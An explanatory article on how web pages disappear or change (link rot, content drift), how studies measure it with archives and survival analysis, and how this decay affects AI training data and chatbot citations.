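# How decay of the web record degrades what AI systems can know and cite

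## How web pages disappear and where AI systems depend on them

The web record consists of the pages published on the World Wide Web and the copies that libraries and other organisations have kept of them. It decays constantly as owners delete, move or rewrite pages or stop paying for their domains, and archives save only part of what is lost. The Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* reports that 38% of the pages the Pew Research Center sampled from 2013 were no longer accessible ten years later.

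The decay affects artificial intelligence because language models, the programs behind chatbots, learn from enormous amounts of text, much of it from web pages. Many chatbots also search the web while answering and link to what they find. A page may therefore disappear before a model's developers collect it, before a chatbot looks for it, or before a reader clicks the link.

### What happens when a browser requests a page

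A web address (URL) combines a site's name, called its domain, with the path to one page on that site. According to *How the web works*, an introduction in Mozilla's MDN documentation for web developers, the browser first looks up the domain in the Domain Name System (DNS). The DNS matches domain names with the numerical addresses of servers, the computers that store websites. The browser then connects to the server and requests the page. The server replies with a three-digit status code. If the code is 200, which means success, the server also sends the page and the browser displays it.

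Some replies include a new address for the page, with code 301 if the move is permanent and 302 if it is temporary. The browser follows this redirect automatically, so the reader may not notice it. Codes from 400 to 499 mean that the server cannot or will not fulfil the request, and codes from 500 to 599 mean that the server has a fault.

What a visitor gets from a missing page depends on what its owner did, since different actions break the request at different steps.

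| What happened | Where the request fails | What comes back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The owner deleted the page | At the server, which has nothing at that path | 404 (not found), or 410 (gone) if the owner marks the removal as permanent |
| The owner reorganised the site and left a redirect | Nowhere | 301, then 200 from the new address |
| The owner reorganised the site and left no redirect | At the server, for the old path only | 404, although the text may survive elsewhere on the site |
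| The domain lapsed | At the DNS lookup | An error message from the browser, with no status code |
| The owner put the page behind a login | At the server, which has the page but does not send it | 401 (sign in first), 403 (forbidden), or a redirect to a sign-in page |

The best known of these codes, 404, is also one of the least informative, because a deleted page, a moved page, a hidden page and a mistyped address can all produce it. According to MDN's *HTTP response status codes*, a server may send 404 instead of 403 to hide the existence of a private page. MDN also advises owners to use 404 when they do not know whether a removal is permanent, and 410 only when they know it is. Lapsed domains are also ambiguous, because the lookup fails only while nobody holds the name. Once somebody buys it, the old address may start working again and lead to advertising.

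Researchers at the Internet Archive count a page as dead if its address returns an error code, fails to connect or has a domain that DNS cannot find. The rule is easy to automate, but it misses soft 404s, which are error or placeholder pages that the server wrongly reports as successes. Google's *Farewell to soft 404s* (2008) gives the example of a site that returns the code 200 and its own homepage for any address that does not exist. Soft 404s can also be accidental, and Google's current guidance for site owners lists a broken database connection and a missing script file among the causes. The Internet Archive's researchers looked only at status codes, as they acknowledge, so some of the pages they counted as alive were probably soft 404s.

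### Link rot, content drift and reference rot

Link rot means that a web address no longer leads to a working page. For example, a news story from 2015 links to a charity's annual review, and the link now returns a 404 error. Content drift means that the address still works but the text there has changed since somebody cited it. The same story links to a bank's list of charges, which now shows this year's figures. Reference rot covers both problems when they affect citations, so both of the story's references have rotted, although one link still opens.

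The term "reference rot" comes from Klein, Van de Sompel and colleagues (2014), in *Scholarly Context Not Found*, a study of web links in scientific articles. They suggest that content drift, in which a page changes while its link still works, attracts less attention than link rot because it happens over a long period and rarely shows up within one browsing session. A changed page also looks like any other page to someone who opens it. A live link is therefore weak evidence that the page still supports the citation. Checking what the author saw requires a copy made close to the time of citing, since a copy from years later may be as misleading as the live page.

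Journal articles are fairly safe from this decay. Publishers give each one a Digital Object Identifier (DOI), a permanent code that leads to the article even if its web address changes. The text seldom changes after publication, and special archives keep copies. Government reports, blogs, software pages and project websites are also cited often, but many have none of these protections.

### Crawls, archives and captures

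A crawler is a program that automatically downloads pages from across the web, and each pass it makes is a crawl. A web archive is a collection of dated copies of pages, called captures. The two archives that matter most for AI systems are the Wayback Machine and Common Crawl, which were built for different users.

The Internet Archive, an American non-profit library, runs the Wayback Machine. According to its *Wayback Machine General Information*, a visitor types in an address, chooses a date and browses the page as it was then. The address of each capture contains a date code that runs from the year down to the second, so 20000229123340 means 29 February 2000 at 12:33:40. A calendar shows a page's captures as coloured dots. *Using the Wayback Machine* explains that blue means a successful reply, green a redirect, orange a code in the 400s and red a code in the 500s. The archive therefore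 keeps error pages along with real ones. An orange dot in 2023 shows that a crawler requested the page that year and got an error, while a blue dot may still mark a soft 404, which is an error page sent with a success code.

A visitor to the Wayback Machine also needs the page's address. The site's search can find homepages but doesn't search the text of individual pages, so a reader who knows only the title of a lost report will have trouble finding it. Much of the web is never archived, because crawlers miss password-protected pages and pages that nobody links to, and some site owners refuse archiving.

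Common Crawl is a non-profit organisation that supplies web text in bulk to programmers and researchers, who process it by machine. About once a month it publishes a new crawl of more than two billion pages, which anyone can download free of charge; the November 2026 release contained 2.2 billion. Stefan Baack of the Mozilla Foundation interviewed its director and its main crawl engineer for *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* (2024), which stresses that Common Crawl is far from a copy of the internet. It takes only a sample of pages from each domain, with more from domains that many other sites link to. It collects the HTML of web pages and rarely takes PDFs. Baack also found the data awkward to use for looking at a single page. This is now a little easier because browsers can fetch the files directly and programmers can build viewers on top of them,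 but the Wayback Machine is still the better choice for ordinary readers.

The Internet Archive has loaded Common Crawl's data from recent years into the Wayback Machine, so a page that only Common Crawl visited may be there too.

The Internet Archive's researchers classify web pages by whether they are still live and whether an archive holds a copy. A preserved page is live and archived. An endangered page is live but not archived, so its deletion would be final. A rescued page is dead but archived, and a vanished page is dead and not archived. These labels apply to an address and don't show which version of the text an archive holds, which can matter more for a page that changed during its life.

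### Where AI systems depend on the record

An invented example shows how the loss reaches an AI system. In 2019 a town council publishes a flood risk report online, in which it estimates that 400 homes are in danger. In 2021, after a new survey, council staff replace the text at the same address and raise the number to 650. In 2024 the council redesigns its website, and staff delete the report without leaving a redirect, so the address now returns a 404 error.

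AI systems depend on the web first through the training snapshot, a fixed body of web text, gathered up to some date, on which developers train a language model. Common Crawl is a very common source of this text. A 2024 Mozilla Foundation study, cited by Common Crawl, found that at least 64% of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023 were trained on filtered versions of its data. Developers filter the raw crawl because it contains a lot of unwanted material, such as menus, error messages, duplicates and abuse. Baack notes that some large companies, including Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI, also run their own crawlers. Several leading developers no longer disclose what they train on.

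Which figure a model learns from the council report depends largely on when the page was crawled. A snapshot from 2020 can contain only 400, and a model trained on it may keep giving 400 for as long as people use it. A snapshot from 2022 should contain 650, but it might not. Common Crawl's crawler estimates how often each page changes and returns less and less often to pages that seldom change (Common Crawl, 2026). A report that had not changed for two years is the kind of page it would put off revisiting. A developer who combines crawls from several years may give the model both figures, perhaps without a date on either.

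Deletion takes longer to have an effect. Common Crawl does not rewrite its old files, so a developer who includes a 2022 crawl in 2026 can still get the report, two years after it left the council's site. A developer who uses only crawls from 2025 onwards misses the report but probably gets some of the newspaper stories that quoted it. If the council published the report only as a PDF, Common Crawl may never have had it.

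Common Crawl's *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) lists a separate set of files for replies with a status code other than 200, which keeps the council's 404 apart from the ordinary text. If the new site had returned its homepage with a 200 instead, the crawler would presumably have stored that homepage as the current content of the report's address, and only the developer's filters could have kept it from reaching the model.

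Many systems supplement the snapshot with grounding, which means basing an answer on documents retrieved when the question is asked. The system turns the question into a search, fetches the text of some of the results and gives the model both the question and the text. The model then writes an answer and lists the addresses of the pages. A grounded chatbot with an old snapshot can still give the figure of 650 in 2022 if the search finds the page and the search index, the stored collection of pages from which results come, includes the revision.

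After the deletion, what the chatbot finds depends on how the search index treats dead pages. Google removes a page from its index when its crawler gets a 404 error at that address. It keeps pages for a while when the server reports an internal error, and drops them within days when it cannot reach the server at all. Other companies' indexes may work differently. Until the crawler next visits the council's site, a search can still turn up the deleted report. After that, the search finds nothing from the council, and the chatbot may fall back on a 2019 newspaper article that gives the number as 400, a figure the council had corrected. A 301 redirect to a new copy would have avoided this, because Google's crawler follows the redirect and treats it as a strong sign that the new address should replace the old one.

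Changes to a web page also affect readers who check a citation later. Suppose that in 2020 a chatbot answered "400 homes" and linked to the right report. A reader who follows the link in 2022 finds 650 and may reasonably conclude that the chatbot misread its source. A reader who follows it in 2025 gets a 404 error and cannot tell whether the report was removed or the chatbot made up the address, as language models sometimes do. A Wayback Machine capture from before the revision would show that the report originally said 400. If the only capture dates from 2022, the report counts as rescued, but the text behind the answer is lost. If no capture exists anywhere, the report has vanished, and the correct answer and citation look the same as fabricated ones.

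If the chatbot answered from training alone, it is harder to tell which archived copy of a page to check. The answer may rest on a version that a crawler downloaded years earlier, so a copy from the day of the answer could show the wrong text. The reader would need to know when the developers collected the page, which they may not have disclosed.

The best starting point for dealing with this loss is how fast links die, because that rate determines how much the other tasks matter. The next task is to check whether pages that still open contain the text that was cited, and whether pages that no longer open have an archived copy. The same methods can then be used to work out what a training snapshot has lost and to keep retrieved sources current while a system is answering questions. Once a system has given an answer, the task is to tell whether a missing source is dead or was invented. This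 is much easier if someone saved the evidence when the answer was made. Saving that evidence is the last task, although in practice it has to happen before any source is lost.

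## Measuring how fast links die

To measure link rot, a researcher takes a list of web addresses, has a program request each one, and applies a rule to decide which replies mean the page is dead. The list, the program and the rule all affect the result. Estimates for roughly the same period range from 38% to 66% dead. Chance cannot explain the gap, because a random sample of a million pages has a margin of error of about 0.1 percentage points.

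The 38% figure comes from *When Online Content Disappears* (Chapekis, Bestvater and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Pew Research Center. *Some URLs Are Immortal, Most Are Ephemeral* (2024), by Old Dominion University's Web Science and Digital Libraries group, found about 65% of links dead in a much larger sample from the Wayback Machine. The two teams made different choices about method at almost every step.

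### Choosing the addresses

Nobody has a list of every page that ever existed, so researchers draw on lists made for other purposes. The Pew team used Common Crawl. For each year from 2013 to 2023, the team picked about 91,000 pages at random, from the March/April crawl where there was one, for a total of 999,989. Since the crawler had downloaded every page, the team knew that each had once existed, but not how old it was. A page in the 2013 crawl might have gone up that spring or in 1999.

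A single crawl also overrepresents long-lived pages. Suppose a site publishes two pages every year, one that stays up for ten years and one that it removes after twelve months. On any given day, ten long-lived pages and one short-lived page are online, so a crawler that visits once finds ten times as many long-lived pages, although the site published equal numbers of each. Any sample of pages that were alive on one date has this bias and overstates how long pages last.

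*Longitudinal Sampling of URLs From the Wayback Machine* (Garg, Alam and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Old Dominion team drew its sample from the archive. The Wayback Machine's index had 1.75 trillion lines, roughly one per capture, sorted by address. The team worked from a shorter index, also kept by the Internet Archive, that contains every 6,000th line. A page with more than 6,000 captures is certain to appear in the shorter index, while a page with a single capture has one chance in 6,000, so the raw list leaned heavily towards famous sites.

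The team then filtered and rebalanced the list. It removed images and scripts, which left 92 million web pages, and aimed for about a million first captured in each year. To limit large domains, it kept at most K × log(N) + C addresses from a domain that had N of them, with C set to 1 and K between 1 and 5 depending on the year. This cut Yahoo from 456,900 addresses to 489. For most years it also removed 90% of the domains that had only one address in the sample. The early years still had too few addresses, so it added home pages for 1996 to 2002 and merged 1996–2000 into one group. The final sample had 27.3 million addresses and 3.8 billion captures.

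Garg and colleagues don't claim that their sample represents the web, and they call a perfectly representative one infeasible. Their corrections are sensible, but they affect the results. For example, home pages outlive other pages, so adding them to the 1990s portion makes early addresses look unusually durable.

Other researchers start from web addresses that have been cited. Hennessey and Ge (2013), in *A cross disciplinary study of link decay*, took 14,489 from the abstracts of scientific articles. To estimate how long an AI system's citations will last, researchers should likewise sample the citations themselves, because neither a crawl nor an archive index resembles the mix of pages that a chatbot links to.

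### Sending the request

Hennessey and Ge noticed that some addresses always opened in a browser but always failed in their script, because the servers blocked software they did not recognise. When the script identified itself as an ordinary browser, the number of failures fell.

A single failed request doesn't show that a link is dead, because servers go down for maintenance and come back. Hennessey and Ge tried every address three times a day for 30 days and counted a page as available if it responded at least 90% of the time. About 3% of addresses responded at least once but less than 90% of the time. Some pages stay offline for longer. Frew, Nelson and Weigle (2025), in *Coming Back Differently*, studied 8,824 pages that went offline and later returned.

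The Pew team checked links in four rounds between 12 October and 6 November 2023. The first round used a plain request with a one-second limit. The second retried everything that had not returned a 200, using varied browser identities. The third, two weeks after the first, retried pages that had returned no code or a 429 (too many requests) and allowed them more time. The fourth looked up the domains that DNS had failed to find. Anyone repeating this on a smaller list should use a longer initial limit than one second.

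### Deciding what counts as dead

Chapekis and colleagues counted a page as gone if its domain was missing from DNS or its server returned one of nine codes: 204, 400, 404, 410, 500, 501, 502, 503 or 523. They counted everything else as accessible, including refusals, soft 404s and most timeouts. They call this the most conservative estimate possible, and it is best read as a lower bound. The Old Dominion group counted a page as alive only if the request ended in a success code, so a page that refuses robots is dead in their study but accessible in the Chapekis study.

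The difference between a dead page and one that refuses automated requests matters more every year, because so many sites now refuse them. Zhang (2026), in *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, fetched 7,293 pages in October 2026 with a simple program, and 21.5% returned a refusal (401, 403 or 429). When Zhang retried the refused pages with a real browser engine, 43.5% returned a 200. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked addresses cited by chatbots and did not count 403 replies as dead. When they audited such replies with a real browser, 99.7% of the pages were not dead. Connection errors and unusual codes were less clear, though most of those pages were also live or blocked.

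A single website can distort a measured rate of link failure. When Rao and colleagues tested the addresses cited by OpenAI's GPT-5.1, 18.2% were on Reddit, which restricts automated checks. After opening some of these by hand, they treated them all as alive and found that 8.5% of the model's addresses failed. If they had counted every Reddit address as dead, the figure would have been 26.7%. The simplest protection is to report refused checks as a separate category, which lets readers see how much of the total depends on them.

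Soft 404s, which are missing pages that return a 200 status code, cause the opposite error. To find them, Zhang requested a nonexistent page from each site, using a random 16-character string in the address. Of the sites that answered, 13.1% returned a 200, so a checker that reads only status codes may count deleted pages on those sites as live. Among 4,795 addresses from ExpertQA, a 2023 collection of expert-checked AI answers with their sources, 11.8% were dead by status code. The share was 16.0% when Zhang also counted error pages, substitute pages and parked domains that returned a 200.

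Zhang's best simple test for replies without usable content flags a page if the request ended at the site's homepage, if the text closely matches the site's reply to a made-up address, or if the page has fewer than 930 characters of text. It caught 86% of these replies and wrongly flagged about 6% of the good ones. The exact percentages may be off, because a language model supplied the labels behind them and a person checked only 60 of those labels. The test also flags working pages that need scripts to display their text, so someone should check a flagged page in a browser before recording its link as dead.

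### Following redirects

In June 2023 only 15% of the Old Dominion addresses returned a success code directly, while 40% redirected. The group followed the redirects for up to ten steps, and about half ended at a live page. More than half of the addresses it counted as alive therefore worked only through a redirect.

Most redirects that reached an end were harmless, such as a switch from http to https. About 3.5 million led instead to another site, a homepage, a login page or an online pharmacy. Requests for 489 addresses on 82 domains ended at the YouTube video used in the "rickrolling" prank. The group points out that all 3.5 million could be counted as dead, whatever the final status code, which would lower its share of living pages by up to 13 percentage points.

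In *Beyond "[at]"* (2026), a study of computer scientists' homepages, 26.0% of the homepage links that still worked redirected, and 36.1% of those no longer led to a page about the scholar, so about 9% of the working links opened the wrong page. Some links keep redirecting without reaching a page. In *Tracking research software outputs in the UK* (2025), 309 addresses exceeded a limit of 30 redirects, which may be a defence against scraping.

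Whether a moved page counts as dead depends on what the measurement is for. A copy at a new address is enough for a reader who wants the text, but may not be for someone checking whether an old citation still works by itself. The choice can change the measured lifespan a great deal, and the clearest figures come from outside web research. Gurov (2026), in *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code*, followed 32.5 million lines of software and found that the median life of a line fell from 3.0 years to 1.3 when moved and rewritten lines counted as dead.

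### What the two studies found

By October 2023, a quarter of the Pew pages were gone: 16% had disappeared from sites that still worked, and 9% were on domains that had stopped working entirely. The eleven yearly figures below average nearly 27%, the same share of dead pages that the Internet Archive gives for this sample. The share gone by year of crawl was as follows:

| Year of crawl | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
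| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gone by October 2023 | 38% | 35% | 31% | 30% | 26% | 31% | 32% | 27% | 22% | 15% | 8% |

Pages disappear fastest at first, and then losses slow down. Of the 2023 pages, 8% had disappeared in about half a year. At that pace, about 83% of the 2013 pages would have been gone by the time of the check, but only 38% were. Many weak pages disappear quickly, and those that survive their first years tend to last. Losses don't rise smoothly with age, and the dip at 2017 suggests that the mix of pages in Common Crawl changed between crawls, so a difference of a few percentage points between neighbouring years is weak evidence about how fast links die.

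Chapekis and colleagues also followed links on pages that were online in spring 2023.

| Pages checked | Links checked | Dead links | Pages with at least one dead link |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500,000 on US government sites | A tenth of those on each page | 6% | 21% |
| 500,000 on 2,063 news sites | Half of those leading to other sites | 5% | 23% |
| About 50,000 English Wikipedia articles | All external links in "References" | 11% | 54% |

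The last column understates the problem for government and news sites, where the team followed only some of the links on each page. City governments had the highest rate of pages with broken links. Popularity made little difference among news sites, with a dead link on 25% of pages on the most visited sites and 26% on the least visited. The percentages of dead links are well below the 25% for pages, probably because editors keep adding new links and repair some old ones.

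In the Old Dominion study, 35.3% of the 27.3 million addresses were alive in 2023. Another 25.1% returned a code in the 400s, and 39.6% failed for other reasons, such as a missing domain, a timeout or a server error. About 40% of the addresses that the Wayback Machine first captured between 2012 and 2021 were alive.

The group also estimated how long dead pages had lived, counting from the first successful capture to the first failure after the last successful one. The median was 2.3 years overall, 8.8 years for home pages and 1.3 years for deeper pages, which have a path after the domain name. Hennessey and Ge had found the same pattern among scientific links, where each extra level in the path was associated with a lifespan about a year and a half shorter. Most citations lead to deeper pages, so a figure that includes many home pages overestimates how long cited pages last.

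### Why the estimates run from 38% to 66%

The highest figure comes from Patrick Stox of Ahrefs, a company that sells data to website owners who want to rank higher in search results. His *At Least 66.5% of Links to Sites in the Last 9 Years* (2022) examined links to about two million websites and found that at least 66.5% of the links Ahrefs' crawler had recorded since January 2013 were dead. This figure pools nine years of links, so the comparable Pew figure is 25%, which also pools its years. Other writers often compare it with Pew's 38%, which covers only 2013 and makes the gap look smaller.

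The two studies measured different events. Stox asked whether a link on some other page still pointed to the sampled site. He counted the link as rotted if somebody had deleted the page containing it, redirected that page, or edited the link out, even if the sampled site still worked. Of the lost links, 34.2% had disappeared from pages that still existed, 47.7% were on pages that Ahrefs had dropped from its index for various reasons, and only 4.11% were on pages that now returned "not found". His figure is useful to a site owner who wants to keep incoming links, but it is almost no use for estimating whether a cited page will open.

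| Study | Source of the addresses | Period | What counts as gone | Share gone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chapekis and colleagues | A crawl of live pages | 2013 only | Nine codes, or no domain | 38% |
| Chapekis and colleagues | Crawls of live pages | 2013–2023 | Nine codes, or no domain | 25% |
| Old Dominion University's group | A web archive's index | 2012–2021 | Any ending except success | About 60% |
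| Old Dominion University's group | A web archive's index | 1996–2021 | Any ending except success | 64.7% |
| Stox | A company's link index | 2013–2022 | The linking page or the link is gone | 66.5% |

The gap between Pew and Old Dominion is harder to explain, since both checked whether pages still open. Part of it comes from how they define a dead page. Old Dominion's 25.1% counts both refusals and deletions, and the group doesn't report the share of each.

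Part of the difference also comes from how the URLs were chosen. An archive's index includes addresses that never worked when the crawler visited, and 11% of the Old Dominion sample had no successful capture. Some of these may have been mistyped links or error pages from the start, but any that failed in 2023 still counted as dead. Common Crawl's pages had all worked once, but a single yearly crawl misses many short-lived pages that an archive captures over 25 years of visits. The Old Dominion sample may be more realistic in that respect. Neither figure is simply wrong, but the Pew figure is best quoted as a minimum.

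Links that people chose to publish die at rates closer to Pew's. Of the outgoing links the Internet Archive collected from *New York Times* pages of 2013, 40% were dead. About three years after the ExpertQA answers were written, Zhang found an even lower share of their cited sources dead, 11.8%, although another 25.7% refused the request and some of those may also have been dead.

The share of working links in a growing collection can hold steady even as older links stop working, because new links usually work. *Tracking research software outputs in the UK* compares two snapshots of a national database of research outputs and reports that 76% of the software links worked in July 2023 and 75% in 2025. Because the number of links grew by 29% in between, measuring the decay would require checking the 2023 links again.

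### Estimating survival by age

The percentage of pages that are dead at a given moment depends on how old they are. To compare groups of different ages, researchers estimate a survival curve, S(t), which is the share of pages still alive at age t. The half-life is the age at which the curve falls to 50%.

Page lifetimes are hard to measure because most studies end before all their pages have died. Some pages also drop out early, perhaps because a site starts to refuse the checker. Statisticians call these cases censored, meaning the researcher knows only that the page lived at least until a certain date. The appendix to *Accurate Evaluation of Quickest Changepoint Detectors via Non-parametric Survival Analysis* (2026) explains that counting censored cases as deaths makes survival look too low, while leaving them out discards the time they were known to be alive.

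Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published the standard solution in 1958, and medical researchers use it constantly; it appears, for example, in *Topology-Informed Survival Analysis of Breast Cancer Patients Using the Mapper Algorithm* (2026). At each time when deaths occur, divide the number of deaths, d, by the number of pages still under observation just before, n. Subtract the result from 1 to get the share that came through. Then multiply the shares together:

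S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … for every time of death up to t

If 20 of 100 pages die in year 1, the share that survives the year is 1 − 20/100 = 0.80. Ten more then drop out of observation because their sites begin to block the checker. Of the remaining 70, 14 die in year 2, so the share that survives that year is 1 − 14/70 = 0.80. The estimated share that survives both years is 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64.

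The shortcuts give other survival rates. If the ten blocked pages count as dead, 56 of 100 pages survive, or 56%. If they are left out from the start, 56 of 90 survive, or 62%. The error grows with the number of blocked pages, which is large on today's web.

The method assumes that pages which drop out would have died at the same rate as the rest. This may not hold on the web. A company in trouble might put its site behind a login a few months before closing it, so the checker would lose track of the pages most likely to die.

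A much worse mistake is to measure only the pages that have died. In the example, 20 of the 34 dead pages (59%) died in the first year, and the typical life of a dead page was about a year. That calculation leaves out the 56 pages that were still alive. Of the whole group, 64% lived beyond two years, and if a fifth of the survivors continued to die each year, the half-life would be just over three years.

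Pew's figures for posts on Twitter (now X) show how misleading a half-life can be when it is based only on posts that disappeared. Pew followed nearly five million tweets from spring 2023 for up to three months. Half of the tweets that disappeared did so within six days, but 82% of all the tweets were still public at the end, so the half-life of the whole group was much longer than six days.

### The two-year half-life

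In a conference poster on the Old Dominion sample, Garg, Alam and colleagues (2024) made a similar mistake when they gave the half-life "of all URLs" as two years. They applied the Kaplan-Meier estimator to 7.4 million pages that were already dead. With no live pages in the data, nothing is censored, and the estimator only measures how long the dead pages lasted. The half-lives are therefore close to the median lifespans: 2 years against 2.3 overall, 9 against 8.8 for home pages, and 1 against 1.3 for deeper pages.

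The sample contradicts the claim. If half the remaining pages died every two years, roughly 15% of the addresses first captured between 2012 and 2021 would have been alive in 2023, but the group found about 40%. More than half of the addresses first captured in 2020 were still alive about three years later, while fewer than half of those from 2019 were alive after about four. These results suggest that recent pages have a half-life between three and four years, even under a rule that counts refusals as deaths.

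Pew's data suggest a much longer half-life. None of its eleven yearly groups had lost half its pages, and 62% of the 2013 pages were still accessible after ten years, whereas a two-year half-life would have left about 3%. Pew's rule is lenient and its sample favours durable pages, so its half-life of more than ten years is probably too long for the web as a whole.

The Old Dominion group also left out 6.4 million addresses with only one capture and 2.3 million others that had never returned a success, and many of these were probably short-lived. It dated each death to the first failed visit, which could come years after the page actually died, since the Wayback Machine had not visited 83% of the addresses at all in 2021. Both choices make page lifetimes look longer, while leaving out pages that were still alive makes them look shorter. The comparison with the 40% still alive suggests that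 this last effect is the strongest.

Hennessey and Ge had avoided the mistake a decade earlier by keeping live pages in their data as censored cases. They found a median life of 9.3 years for web addresses in scientific abstracts, ranging from 6.9 years in oncology to 13.3 in medicine. Their links date from 1996 to 2010, so the figure may not hold for pages published today.

The poster's number is still useful if worded correctly. Of the pages that had died by 2023, half were dead within about two years of their first capture. Together with Pew's 8% loss in half a year, this is a good reason to check new citations within months. A team that wants a half-life for its own citations should record the date and result of every check, including successful ones, and count pages that are still live in the calculation.

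## Checking whether a cited page still says what it said

A successful link check shows only that a page still opens. If its content has changed since it was cited, a reader may mistake the new text for the evidence originally cited, as Jones, Van de Sompel and colleagues point out in *Scholarly Context Adrift* (2016).

Justice Stephen Breyer's dissent in *FCC v. Fox Television Stations*, a 2009 United States Supreme Court case, cited a count of stations from the website of the Corporation for Public Broadcasting, which distributed federal money to public radio and television. *Perma* (Zittrain, Albert and Lessig, 2014) reports that the corporation updates the count without dating the change, and that the figure on the site no longer matched the one in the opinion. A reader who compares the two may well conclude that Breyer copied the number wrongly, although he may have copied it correctly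 from an earlier version. Only a copy of the page from 2009 could settle the question. A reader who looks only at the current page may instead quote the new number as the one Breyer relied on.

To measure drift, a researcher compares the version the citing author saw with the current version. The researcher finds a capture from close to the citation date, extracts the text of both versions, scores how similar they are, and chooses the score below which a page counts as changed. Each step can introduce errors.

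### Finding the version the author saw

Authors seldom record when they visited a page, so researchers usually work from the publication date, which may be months later. Massicotte and Botter (2017), in *Reference Rot in the Repository*, tried to allow for this delay when they studied doctoral dissertations at Concordia University in Montreal. Students there submit three months before graduating, so the two librarians looked for captures from about six months before graduation. They used the student's own access date instead if there was one.

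A capture from the wrong date can bias the result in either direction. Suppose an author cites a page in March, the owner rewrites it in April, and an archive first captures it in May. The capture matches the live page, so the researcher finds no drift, although the cited text is gone. If the owner instead rewrote the page in February and the only capture is from January, the researcher finds drift, although the live page is what the author saw.

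Klein and colleagues accepted any capture made within 14 days of publication. The rule is easy to automate, but Klein and Van de Sompel (2015) admit in *Reference rot in web-based scholarly communication and link decoration* that they chose the window somewhat arbitrarily. A news page can change several times in 14 days, while a PDF may stay the same for ten years and still fail the test because no crawler visited within the window.

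Jones and colleagues compared captures instead of using a fixed window. For each link, they took the last capture before publication and the first one after it. If the two had identical text, they assumed the author had seen that text too, however far apart the captures were. The homepage of the IceCube Neutrino Observatory shows why they needed both captures. An article published on 15 August 2009 cites it, and the captures from 8 May and 27 August are completely different. A researcher with only one of them could easily have mistaken it for the cited version.

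The team started with 1,059,742 links from scientific articles and searched 19 web archives for captures of each page from before and after the article's publication date. They could download both captures for 680,136 links and compare the text for 648,253. The text was identical for 313,591 links, about 30% of the original set. Pages that change often tend to fail this test, so the links that passed probably lead to more stable pages than the average citation does.

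### Extracting the text

Comparing the code of two versions of a web page would exaggerate drift, because site owners change layouts much more often than they change facts. Jones and colleagues cite a study in which only 11% of a typical page's structural elements survived for a year. Researchers therefore strip out the code and compare the words, but those words usually still include adverts and sidebar lists of recent headlines, which change constantly.

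Archives add their own text to captured pages, so an unchanged page looks different from its capture unless a script removes the additions. Jones and Shankar (2016) met this problem while preparing the captures for the larger study and describe it in *Rules of Acquisition for Mementos and Their Content*. The Wayback Machine puts a banner on each page, and the UK National Archives adds a banner and the words "[ARCHIVED CONTENT]". Archives that run the Wayback software can also supply the original file without these additions.

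Other faults can make a script compare the wrong text altogether:

- The Internet Archive stores some redirects as short notices that send a browser onwards after a delay. About 84,000 captures were notices of this kind, and a simple script would have compared the notice with the live page.
- WebCite, an archive for scholarly citations, returned the same outer frame for different captures, so a simple script would have found two unrelated pages identical.
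- Some old pages used character encodings that the archive labelled wrongly, which turned letters into symbols.
- A popular text extractor returned nothing at all for some pages. Two empty results match perfectly, so a script has to discard them.

A live page can also mislead. Zittrain and colleagues note that more and more sites personalise their pages or vary them by region, so two people who open the same address on the same day may see different text.

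### Scoring similarity

Jones and colleagues used four measures and converted each to a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 means no difference. Simhash reduces each text to a fingerprint of 64 bits and counts how many match. The Jaccard and Sørensen-Dice scores compare the sets of characters that the texts contain. If A and B are those sets,

Jaccard = 100 × (characters in both) / (characters in either)

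Sørensen-Dice = 100 × 2 × (characters in both) / (characters in A + characters in B)

Cosine similarity compares the words and gives more weight to distinctive ones. The team averaged the four scores for each page.

The paper tests the measures on three short texts. "Birds eat cats" contains 10 different characters, counting the space, and "birds eat cake" contains the same 10 plus a k. The Jaccard score is therefore 10/11, or 90.9%, and the Sørensen-Dice score is 20/21, or 95.2%.

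| Measure | "birds eat cats" and "cats eat birds" | "birds eat cats" and "birds eat cake" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simhash | 67.2 | 73.4 |
| Jaccard | 100 | 90.9 |
| Sørensen-Dice | 100 | 95.2 |
| Cosine | 100 | 50.3 |
| Average | 91.8 | 77.5 |

Reversing the claim lowers the average by only 8 points, while changing what the birds eat lowers it by more than 22. The average measures how much wording two texts share, and is a poor guide to whether they make the same claim.

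Two unrelated pages could also average about 57 on this scale, even with a cosine score of 0. Nearly all long English texts use the same letters, so the pages might have a Jaccard score of 85 and a Sørensen-Dice score of 92. Their Simhash score would be around 50, because two random bits match half the time.

### Choosing a threshold

The strictest rule counts any score below 100 as drift. Jones and colleagues used it to pick their captures and checked that it rarely rejects an unchanged page. Some servers send a version tag or a date of last change with a page, and some archives keep these. The tag or date matched in 120,734 pairs of captures, and 98.9% of those pairs scored 100 on all four measures.

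The strict rule suits the choice of captures, where a wrong one would spoil the comparison, but it is much too strict for deciding whether a citation still works. If a site adds one item to its menu, every page on it counts as "drifted". A lower threshold can miss changes that matter. In the invented example of the council's flood report, staff replaced 400 homes with 650. If that were the only edit to a long document, the average score would stay very close to 100, and the page would pass as unchanged at a threshold of 80 or even 95, although the only fact anyone cited was gone.

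No threshold for the whole page can solve this, because the score doesn't depend on which sentence the author used. It is better to use the score only for sorting. Pages with identical text need no further attention. For the rest, someone looks for the cited passage in the live page and, if it is missing there, in the capture. Massicotte and Botter did something similar by saving the dissertation text around each link, which showed them what the student had used the page for.

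### Links in scientific articles and theses

The best known figure on reference rot is that one scientific article in five suffers from it. Klein and colleagues started with 3.5 million articles from 1997 to 2012. The articles came from arXiv, a repository of papers mainly in physics, mathematics and computer science; from the publisher Elsevier; and from PubMed Central (PMC), an archive of biomedical research. The team found about 4 million web addresses and kept the million or so that led to ordinary web pages instead of journal articles. Older links had died more often:

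| Source of the articles | Dead links, 2005 articles | Dead links, 2012 articles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| arXiv | 18% | 13% |
| PMC | 36% | 14% |
| Elsevier | 41% | 22% |

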